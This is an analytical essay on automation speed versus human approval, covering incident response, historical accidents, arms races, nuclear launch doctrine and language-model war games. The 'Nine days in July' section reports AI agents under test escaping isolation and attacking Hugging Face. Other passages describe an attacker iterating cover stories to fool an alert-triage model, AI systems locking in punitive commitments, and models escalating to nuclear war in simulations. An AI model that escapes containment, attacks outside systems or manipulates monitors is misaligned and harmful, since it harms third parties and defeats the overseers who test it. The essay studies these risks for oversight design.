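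The simulated reviewers also seem too accurate. Canale gives them a delay but doesn't mention how often they wrongly dismiss an attack, whereas the people in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands. If his reviewers missed 15 of the 32 attacks they contained, human review would do no better than automatic containment. Real reviewers who face 76 alerts a day might well miss that large a share.

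Attackers adapt as well. In another of Canale's experiments, a simulated attacker could see the model's verdict and try again with a new cover story. It got the smaller model to close about 15 of 27 additional cases within eight attempts. Faster containment also does not help against attacks that raise no alert. The improved system detected 88% of attacks of the kinds its rules had been tuned for, but only 17% of other kinds. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detection methods found the known intruders only once, even when he allowed 100 false alarms a day.

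### What can a mistaken response damage?

The Cipher Brief piece calls for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and actions with narrow effects from those with broad effects. Common defensive actions differ greatly in both respects.

| Action | Can somebody undo it? | Who suffers from a mistake? | Case for acting without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one machine | Yes, by reconnecting it | One user, or many if it runs a shared service | Strong for an office laptop |
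| Block an address | Yes, and the block can expire | Everyone who shares the address | Good with a short time limit |
| Disable an account | Yes, if someone else can restore it | The owner, and any programs that use the account | Good for most staff, weaker for administrators |
| Patch a live service | Often, but not always any damage to data | Everyone who uses the service | Weak without prior testing |
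| Strike back | Usually not | Possibly the owner of a hijacked computer | None |

Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, built a system that responds to security alerts at schools and universities. Many students may share one internet address, so blocking an attacker could cut off a whole computer lab. The system therefore checks a list of protected addresses when an alert arrives, and again just before it acts. Its blocks have time limits, and administrators can reverse them. Fixed rules choose the response, while a language model only gives advice.

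High-risk alerts can go straight to containment, while medium-risk alerts wait for a person and low-risk ones go on a watch list. The expected-loss comparison supports leaving people out of the most serious cases unless a mistaken response would also do great harm. The same alert might justify isolating a laptop at once, but not the payroll server on payday. The list of protected addresses covers some of these cases, but it also shields an attacker who gets control of a protected machine.

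In laboratory tests, the system followed its rules in all 30 borderline cases and processed each alert in about 33 seconds on average. Huynh and colleagues began with simulated alerts already in the database, so these tests do not show how often the system would block the wrong people.

Although disabling an account is easy to reverse in principle, disabling the account of the engineer who is dealing with the attack removes the person best able to help, and perhaps the only one who can restore access. One of the mistaken actions Canale describes is the isolation of an engineer during an incident. A company can reduce the risk by keeping a separate emergency account that the automatic system can't disable.

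Patching is harder to automate because a single bad patch can reach every customer, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024. AI tools can now write patches as well as find flaws, so pressure to skip the review will grow. Defenders can usually take a provisional action, such as switching off the vulnerable feature, while somebody tests the patch on a few machines. This works badly when a service cannot run without the feature, and in that case an untested patch may sometimes be the lesser risk.

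Counterattacking is the cyber defence least suited to automation, because attackers often work through computers that belong to someone else. An automatic counterattack would hit those owners' computers before anyone had found out who was responsible.

### Nine days in July

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated.

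The best chance for an automatic response came on the first day, at OpenAI, where a rule could have paused the test as soon as an agent contacted an outside computer. Pausing a test is easy to reverse and affects almost nobody else, so there would have been little reason to wait for approval. People would have had to write the rule beforehand and make sure something was monitoring the connection.

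Automatically isolating the affected machines at Hugging Face might have shortened the two-day attack, if the company's detection software had recognised it. Striking back would have been reckless, because the attackers' identity was still unknown a week after the attack ended.

A human decision to pause testing could have helped on 16 July. If OpenAI had paused its cyber tests that day until it had checked whether its own agents were involved, it would have contained them four days sooner. That is easier to see in hindsight, and a company that paused after every reported break-in would get little testing done. But a company running hundreds of agents trained to hack has more reason than most to check its own logs first.

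In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise later that month, staff took an hour to stop the agents after the alert, so an automatic shutdown would have saved at most an hour. An alert on the first day could have saved most of the three days that passed before the actual alert.

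## How can speed itself cause harm?

Speed can cause harm in four ways. Losses build up before anyone can stop them, one error reaches everything at once, a process leaves no slack for anyone to intervene, and people and machines make worse judgments when rushed. Human approval helps with only some of these problems.

### Losses before the halt

When an automated process goes wrong, the loss before somebody halts it is roughly

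damage per minute × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

If a firm makes a process ten times faster but its staff respond no faster, each fault does ten times the damage, even if faults are no more common.

On 1 August 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. A technician had copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting that turned on the new feature turned on the old code there instead. The old code was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 engineers had moved the function that counted the shares,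 and nobody had retested the old code since. It kept trading and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened, as an internal system sent them 97 emails about it, starting an hour and a half earlier at 8:01. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw at once that a huge position was building up, but the firm spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. It had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code on those servers too.

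If they had disconnected the system after five minutes and looked for the cause afterwards, the loss at the average rate would have been about $50 million. It might have been lower, because the failed repair increased the losses in the later minutes.

Nobody could have approved each trade, because Knight's system made about 1,500 a second. A person could have approved the 212 customer orders, but there was nothing wrong with them. An automatic stop would have worked much better. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate it passed the limit in under a second. At that rate, even a limit a hundred times higher would have stopped trading within 90 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million.

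The SEC also thought that a second technician could have prevented the incident by checking the new software. That check is a human approval step too, but Knight could have done it days earlier, when nothing was urgent.

### The author as a speed limit

Faults can also build up over months faster than people correct them. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, quotes Mario Zechner, a programmer who built a framework for AI agents and is unhappy with how developers use agents to write software. Zechner says people and agents both make mistakes, but a person can add only so many to a program in a day. With many agents, small faults accumulate faster than anyone notices.

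Suppose a developer writes 200 lines a day with one fault per 100 lines, and her team can find and fix five faults a day. The team easily keeps up with the two faults she adds. If agents write 20,000 lines a day with the same fault rate, they add 200 faults and the backlog grows by 195 a day. Even with a tenth as many faults per line, the agents add 20 a day, which leaves 300 unfixed after 20 working days. Faults can also interact badly, and the number of pairs that might do so rises from 45 with ten faults to almost 45,000 with 300.

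Agents can also find and fix faults, so the team's limit of five a day may be out of date. Zechner offers no measurements, and it is unclear how often repair keeps up. He recommends generating no more code per day than you can review, and writing the most important parts, like the overall architecture, by hand. Willison agrees that developers need more discipline but is not convinced that writing by hand is the best way to get it. Zechner's daily limit seems the stronger proposal, because it keeps the useful effect of the old bottleneck without requiring developers to write code by hand.

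### One error on eight million machines

The security company CrowdStrike frequently updates the software on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released an update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had crashed more than eight million devices, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports.

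The formula for loss before a halt is less useful here, because withdrawing the update did not repair machines that had already crashed. A quicker withdrawal would have helped only the machines that hadn't crashed yet. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days after the withdrawal.

The update required the software to examine 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the mismatch had never mattered. An automatic checker passed the new update because it was also designed for 21. A human approver would probably have passed it too, since the fault was in how the update worked with the installed software. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned* criticises the company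 for relying on the checker without testing how such updates ran on real machines.

CrowdStrike now releases these updates to one group of machines at a time and watches for problems before moving on. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. If the first group had contained 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, and the company had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

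Releasing an update in stages delays protection for the last group. The delay hardly matters for an update that gathers data, but it could matter a great deal for one that blocks an attack already under way. A company could reasonably spread the first kind over a day and the second over a few minutes. Customers who choose to wait also depend on others who don't, because somebody has to be in the first group.

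### No slack

A process can also be hard to interrupt because each step sets off the next before anyone can intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow called this tight coupling in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The steps in a tightly coupled system follow a fixed order, with little spare time, stock or equipment between them. Suppose a chemical plant has a holding tank that gives staff 20 minutes to fix the pump after it before the tank fills. If the owner removes the tank to save money, a pump failure becomes an emergency immediately.

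Perrow was most worried about systems that also have complex interactions, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand. Operators then have no time to work out what is happening, and guessing may make it worse. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. Knight's failed repair fits the description well. Removing the newest software was a sensible guess, but the system kept sending orders while the technicians found out that it was wrong. Firms can also be coupled to one another, as in the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading programs reacted to one another's sales within seconds.

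Tight coupling and complex interactions require opposite remedies. In a tightly coupled system, everyone has to follow the rules immediately because there is no time for discussion. But when interactions are complex, people on the spot need to be free to improvise, because nobody foresaw the fault when writing the rules. Perrow thought no organisation could fully do both, and concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

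Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have both properties and still have few serious accidents. They credited training, overlapping checks and a culture in which even junior staff can halt an operation. This is good evidence that organisations can make such accidents rare, but it does not refute Perrow, who never said they would be frequent. His theory is also hard to test, because there is no agreed way to measure coupling.

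### A minute to decide

Haste can also lead to a wrong decision. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado after their system mistook it for a radar-homing missile. They had about a minute to decide, according to the summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The jet's identification equipment had probably lost power, and the crew had only a weak radio link to headquarters. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

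The inquiry thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Haste therefore affected the computer's classification as well as the crew's decision, because the computer had tracked only part of the jet's flight path.

Another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US units fired in 11 engagements during that phase of the war, two of which hit allied aircraft. Hawley thinks the crews largely did what the army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

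More human control did not stop the crew of the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the airliner was detected. He had learned of the possible threat about four minutes before that decision, while he was directing a battle with Iranian gunboats, and had less than a minute for the final choice.

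The false reports that the airliner was descending came mainly from one sailor, whose own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed them on without checking the screen in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously distort the evidence to fit that belief. Another sailor had looked for the flight in the published timetable and missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

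The captain's adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but the captain waited until it was about ten miles away. The new information he received came from a crew who had already made up their minds. A superior officer also agreed to the engagement but had no time to verify the ship's report. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had judged the same aircraft harmless.

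Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway. The inquiry's timings are fairly reliable because they come from the ship's recordings. There is more reason to doubt its conclusion that nobody in the Navy was culpable, because the US military was judging its own officers.

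On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) explains that the unit had recently moved and its radar was misaligned by 107 degrees, so the departing airliner seemed to be heading towards the city. The operator reported the target to his command, got no answer and fired without the order he needed, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020).

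Both articles describe Iran's own interim findings. A Canadian forensic team calls Iran's account of the misalignment unsubstantiated in *Command and Control Failures*, part of its analysis. The team also asks why the operator's superiors did not notice the problem and order him to stand down. The operator's haste may therefore be only part of the explanation.

### What would have helped?

| Case | Would approval of each action have helped? | What else might have helped? |
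|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No, there were 1,500 trades a second | An automatic stop at a position limit |
| Code written by agents | Yes, but only at the reviewers' pace | A daily limit on new code |
| CrowdStrike | Probably not | A slower release that stops when the first machines go silent |
| Tornado | The crew did approve | Narrower criteria for a threat, or a longer wait |
| Iran Air 655 | The captain and a superior did approve | A large display showing whether the aircraft was climbing |
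| Flight 752 | Yes, if the equipment had enforced it | An alignment check before the unit went on duty |

Some of these cases are arguments against keeping a person in the loop. Knight's staff were too slow to stop the losses, so the firm needed a machine to do it. In the Gulf case, people under time pressure introduced the error, and the inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone.

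Flight 752 is the strongest argument here for requiring human approval. The operator was already supposed to treat silence from command as a refusal, but nothing in the equipment stopped him from firing anyway. A lock that only his superiors could release would have blocked the launch unless they had also misidentified the aircraft. It would also have left the unit defenceless if its communications had failed during a real attack.

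### Slowness also kills

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports that the captain normally kept the ship's Phalanx anti-missile gun in manual mode because in automatic mode it might fire at harmless low-flying aircraft. He said there was no time to switch it over. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew noticed the jet change course at 21:07 and radioed the pilot to identify himself at 21:08, as he was firing his second missile.

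Manual control was only part of the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that a Navy inquiry blamed poor command and concluded that the ship could have defended itself before the first hit. Unnamed sources also told the newspaper that the gun may not have been fully working.

After the attack on the *Stark*, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The inquiry into Iran Air 655 listed the *Stark* attack among the reasons for the *Vincennes* captain's decision to fire a year later. A navy that reacts mainly to its last disaster may overcorrect for waiting too long and fire too soon.

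A fairer comparison considers what each policy would have done across the same set of situations, including those where nothing went wrong. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were wrong, a rate of 18%. But the Defense Science Board also reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down an aircraft in about one of every 20,000 sorties. It also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage.

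To judge a slower policy, we need to know how many of those nine missiles would have got through. Suppose a longer wait would have saved the three airmen who died but let through 10% of the missiles. The wait would have saved lives overall only if each missile that got through killed fewer than 3.3 people on average. Many missiles hit nobody, but in 1991 one killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia, so it is uncertain whether waiting would have saved lives.

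Patriot had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, while all nine real targets were ballistic missiles. Waiting longer before firing at suspected radar-homing missiles would probably have saved the Tornado without delaying any of the nine interceptions. In another war, where the enemy had many radar-homing missiles, the same wait might have gotten Patriot crews killed.

Most organisations lack such a complete record, because harm that a policy prevents rarely leads to an inquiry. They can log every decision, including near misses, and replay the logs under a faster and a slower policy. They should also count small losses. If acting quickly prevents 0.01 units of damage on each of 10,000 alarms, it prevents 100 units in total. That outweighs one accident that causes 80 units, even though an outsider would see only the accident.

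A clean record can mislead. A system with a true accident rate of 3 in 1,000 actions has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 actions without an accident. Its owners might conclude from that record that it is safe to run at 1,000 actions an hour, and they would then have about three accidents an hour.

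## What happens when rivals compete to decide faster?

When rivals compete to decide faster, both may give up time to think without either getting ahead. The owner of a chemical plant can slow a process down whenever it worries her, but a navy or a trading firm must also consider what its rival would do with the extra time. Its speed is therefore partly a strategic choice that depends on how the advantage of being faster compares with the accidents that speed causes.

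### Four kinds of race

Suppose two countries each choose whether to keep human approval in their air defences (slow) or remove it (fast). If both are slow, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one is fast, it gets 4 − y, where y is its expected loss from accidents, and the slow country gets 1. If both are fast, neither has an advantage and each gets 2 − x, where x is each country's expected loss from accidents in that case.

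Being fast is better against a slow rival if 4 − y is more than 3, which means y is below 1. It is better against a fast rival if 2 − x is more than 1, which means x is below 1. Each condition can hold or fail, so there are four possible results.

| Accident costs | Best choice for each country | Name of the game | What the countries need |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y both below 1 | Fast, whatever the rival does | Prisoner's dilemma | Enforcement |
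| x below 1, y above 1 | The same as the rival | Stag hunt | Assurance |
| x above 1, y below 1 | The opposite of the rival | Chicken | A way to settle who yields |
| x and y both above 1 | Slow, whatever the rival does | No dilemma | Only knowledge of the risk |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country's sensible choice is to be fast, which leaves both worse off than if they had stayed slow. If x and y are both 0.5, each gets 1.5 instead of 3. A promise to stay slow is not enough, because a country that breaks it while the other keeps it gets 3.5. A penalty of more than 0.5 for being fast would keep both slow. If inspectors caught only half of the cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 1.

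The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If x is 0.5 and y is 1.5, neither country wants to be the only fast one or the only slow one. Each does better by staying slow as long as it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to be fast. Both would keep an agreement to stay slow, even with no penalty for breaking it, if each could see that the other was keeping it.

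If x is 1.5 and y is 0.5, the countries are in a game of chicken, like two drivers who head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each country wants to be the only fast one. If nothing settles which of them yields, each may go fast half of the time. Both are then fast a quarter of the time, and each gets 2 on average. Taking turns would give each an average of 2.25.

When x and y are both above 1, countries race only if they misjudge the risk. Suppose an accident would do 100 units of damage. The expected damage exceeds 1 when the probability of an accident exceeds 1%, and nobody can easily tell 0.5% from 1.5% for a system that has never been in a war. A country that knows the risk should stay slow whether or not its rival knows it too, but it gets 3 if the rival knows and only 1 if the rival doesn't. So it has a selfish reason to share evidence of accidents with its rival.

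Real rivals choose more than once, so each can threaten to speed up its decisions if the other does. That threat can deter both from speeding up, even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided each can see what the other has done. Rivals can easily count each other's ships, but it is very hard for them to see whether the software on board waits for human approval.

### The burglar downstairs

In some races, the side that attacks first has an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. Schelling (1980) illustrates the problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

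In Schelling's numerical example, peace is worth 1 to each side. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5, its victim gets −0.5, and both get 0 if they attack together. A side that is certain the other will attack does better by attacking too, since it gets 0 instead of −0.5. This is crisis instability, in which each side gains by striking first if it expects the other to strike.

How strong that expectation must be depends on how much a lone attack is worth. Let P be the chance that the rival attacks by mistake or irrationally. Holding back gives (1 − P) − 0.5P on average, and attacking gives 0.5(1 − P), so holding back is better as long as P is below 0.5. More generally, if a lone attack is worth h and its victim gets −h, the limit on P is 1 − h. If h is 0.9, a chance of such an attack above 10% is enough to start a war.

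The fears do not build on each other when two calculating players both know P, although Schelling had expected them to. If P is below both players' limits, each knows that the other has no reason to strike, so fear of the other's fear gives neither a reason to attack. If P is above even one player's limit, both attack, so a small increase in P can turn a stable peace into certain war.

Rivals enter a spiral when each depends on an imperfect warning system. A side that becomes more afraid will accept weaker evidence of an attack, so it will miss fewer real attacks but have more false alarms. Its rival then faces a greater danger of mistaken attack and loosens its own criteria. If each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1% plus half of its rival's chance, both chances settle at 2%. If each side instead adds 90% of its rival's chance, they settle at 10%, and if each adds all of it, they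 keep rising. Cutting the time for a human check is one way to loosen the criteria, so a country that does this for its own safety may end up less safe.

Schelling concluded, counterintuitively, that a country may gain by paying for its enemy's warning system, or by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise. If surprise is worth 0.9 but fails half the time on both sides, the limit on P rises from 10% to 55%.

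### Launching before the missiles land

Launch on warning is the policy of firing missiles in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before the attack can destroy them. According to Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, US and Soviet planners thought this would strengthen deterrence because an attacker could not count on destroying the missiles on the ground, and the defender had less reason to fire vulnerable missiles first for fear of losing them.

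The procedure for responding to an attack has to favour speed, and leaders have to rely on the sensors. Designers can often block an unauthorised launch because the events leading up to it differ from those in a real attack. A false warning is harder to catch because it sets off the same procedure as a true one, as happened to the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983.

Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and a convincing false alarm once in 50. Then only one convincing alarm in 21 is real. By the earlier formula F/(F + M), launching is justified only if failing to launch in a real attack is more than 20 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. A crisis makes a real attack more likely, but a leader who waits can usually still retaliate because some missiles would survive.

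The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but decided to rely on retaliating after an attack, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. If warned of an attack, leaders could send a preliminary command that made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Because the preliminary command launched nothing, leaders could give it on weaker evidence. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

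Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has mentioned using nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data on a missile launch, and in 2024 it added mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this wording may be meant to keep attackers guessing, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed. Similarly, according to a US policy document he quotes in the 2006 article, the United States does not rely on launching on warning but keeps the option because it complicates Russian planning.

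### A response nobody can call off

Removing the human decision can also make a threat believable. *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, retells a thought experiment by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz. In it, the US ships blockading Cuba in 1962 are set to fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. Soviet leaders cannot hope that an American captain will hesitate, so the choice between peace and war is theirs.

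An automatic response deters because nobody can call it off, but that also means nobody can stop it from acting on a false alarm, such as a ship that crosses the line because its steering has failed. Horowitz also pointed out that Moscow might have thought the Americans were bluffing about the automatic setting, in which case their ships would have been dangerous without deterring anybody.

Automating retaliation makes it more credible, but this may add little deterrence. Suppose an attacker gains 1 if nobody retaliates and loses 9 if somebody does. Any chance of retaliation above 10% will deter the attacker. If the attacker already thinks a human leader is 50% likely to retaliate, making retaliation certain through automation adds no deterrence and removes the person who might recognise a false alarm. Automation adds the most deterrence when the attacker is nearly sure that people would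 back down, as they might over a single ship.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a system that came close to automatic nuclear retaliation. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a reserve command post could order a launch. Command rockets would fly over the country and transmit the order directly to missiles in their silos.

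People who have studied Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, disagree about how much it left to its officers. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. He wrote that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and everything else was automatic. RAND, a US research organisation, likewise describes it as an automated system in a paper on accidental nuclear war. But David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Cold War arms race, called the officers a "human firewall" in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.

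Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the officers had. Soviet documents show that planners in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, but that too few leaders supported it and the system never ran that way. These documents are the best evidence available, although Podvig warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary. We still can't tell from them whether officers drilled to follow orders would have stopped to think, and some of the people Hoffman describes expected them to behave like parts of a machine.

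It is also unclear what Perimeter was for. A secret system cannot deter anyone, and the planners who wanted the automatic mode also proposed telling the enemy when it was on. Hoffman thinks it was meant to take pressure off ageing leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait to see whether a warning is real. If Hoffman is right, the Soviet Union gave up some human control lower in the chain of command to give its leaders more time for judgement. Blair was more worried that the risk of an accidental launch would rise in a crisis, when leaders would be most likely to switch the system on.

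The United States relied mostly on people rather than machinery to ensure it could retaliate. According to Blair, some military commanders had authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on US soil.

### Committing before thinking

A driver in a game of chicken can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver. This leads to a second race, to commit first. In the air-defence example with x at 1.5 and y at 0.5, the country that commits to being fast gets 3.5, and its rival does best to accept 1. If both commit before either learns what the other has done, each gets 0.5.

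Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that races to commit first could trap advanced AI systems. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, and so make threats when they expect them to work and give in to credible ones. Each agent would benefit if all of them learned more before committing, but each can do better by committing earlier, while it still knows little.

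In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of a fair division, so each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet years later, neither can back down, and they fight a war neither wanted.

One objection is that systems this capable would see the danger. Kokotajlo replies that they would face pressure to commit before they had thought enough to see it. To the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, he answers that people cannot bind themselves for life just by deciding to, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. He calls his claims weakly held and offers no experiment, so they are best taken as a warning about how such agents might behave. The argument also depends on the agents caring little for reputation, since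 an agent that must deal with the same parties again has more to lose by bullying them.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution for artificial superintelligence, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes conditional commitments, in which each side promises to cooperate only if the other has made the same promise. These would solve the prisoner's dilemma above if each country could read the other's promise and be sure it was binding. But the ability to make binding promises that the other side can read would also let both countries lock in incompatible demands.

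### What does a race cost?

Financial markets provide the best measurements of a race for speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both follow the same index of US shares. When one price moves, the other briefly lags, and a fast trader can profit from the gap. As traders got faster, the median duration of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from a gap hardly changed.

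In their model, suppose ten equally fast firms trade the same stock. One firm posts the prices at which it will buy and sell, and then public news changes what the stock is worth. That firm rushes to cancel its old prices while the other nine rush to trade at them. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the posting firm loses the race nine times out of ten. It covers those losses by leaving a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, which ordinary investors pay for. A firm that stopped buying faster equipment would lose these races, so all of them keep buying it and none gets ahead. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and most of the resulting loss is money wasted on speed.

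Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, for example every tenth of a second. All orders in a batch count as simultaneous and trade at a single price. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals benefits only when news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond before a batch closes, which is one-thousandth of the time. The rest of the time, firms have to compete on price.

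Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how often these races happen. Ordinary market data records only the winners, so they used London Stock Exchange records for 43 days in 2015 that also included failed attempts to trade or cancel. Shares in each of the largest companies had about one race a minute. The winner was typically ahead by five to ten millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Each race was worth about £2, but the total came to roughly 0.42 pence for every £100 traded. At that rate, races in stock markets worldwide would be worth around $5 billion a year, but this estimate is much less certain than the London figure because it extrapolates from nine weeks in one city.

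Batch auctions are a good remedy in theory because an exchange can enforce them, and few investors would notice a wait of a tenth of a second. But exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, so they have little reason to end the race for speed. Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020. Countries have a harder problem because they have no equivalent of an exchange operator to enforce a delay, and in war a short delay can matter a great deal.

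### Racing in war games

Nobody has comparable data on fast weapons, so researchers use war games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes one with AI and autonomous weapons in which the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. A single exploratory game can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

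In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender up to full nuclear war. Payne scored the use of battlefield nuclear weapons as 450 and full nuclear war as 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. Nine games were open-ended, and the other twelve had a deadline.

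OpenAI's GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines, where its median peak escalation was 900, than in open-ended games, where it was 175. Against the other models, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with deadlines. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to about 850 in both kinds of game, but it won all six of its open-ended games and only two of its six games with deadlines, losing three to GPT-5.2.

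The models had as much time to think with these deadlines as without them. On every turn in both kinds of game, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and then decided. A deadline meant that the game would end on a known turn, when a losing position would become a final defeat. The results are therefore evidence of how a model behaves when it has nothing left to lose, but little evidence of how haste affects it. Unlike the models, a real government that used nuclear weapons at a deadline would have to deal with the aftermath.

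Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. He thinks the deadlines were the main cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. His explanation is plausible for a shift as large as GPT-5.2's, but a better test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to choose full nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. This raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000, the level for full nuclear war. The opponent could not tell that these were accidents. Better judgement would not remove the danger of such accidents, because a side already close to full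 nuclear war needs only a small mistake to reach it.

Studies disagree on whether AI advisers are more aggressive than people. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute, compared human and AI teams in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The people kept escalating, while the AI played defensively. Another study, cited by Payne, found models more aggressive than human experts. These contradictory results support the advice in a War on the Rocks article that researchers should calibrate AI players before drawing conclusions from their games.

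### Will a rival wait?

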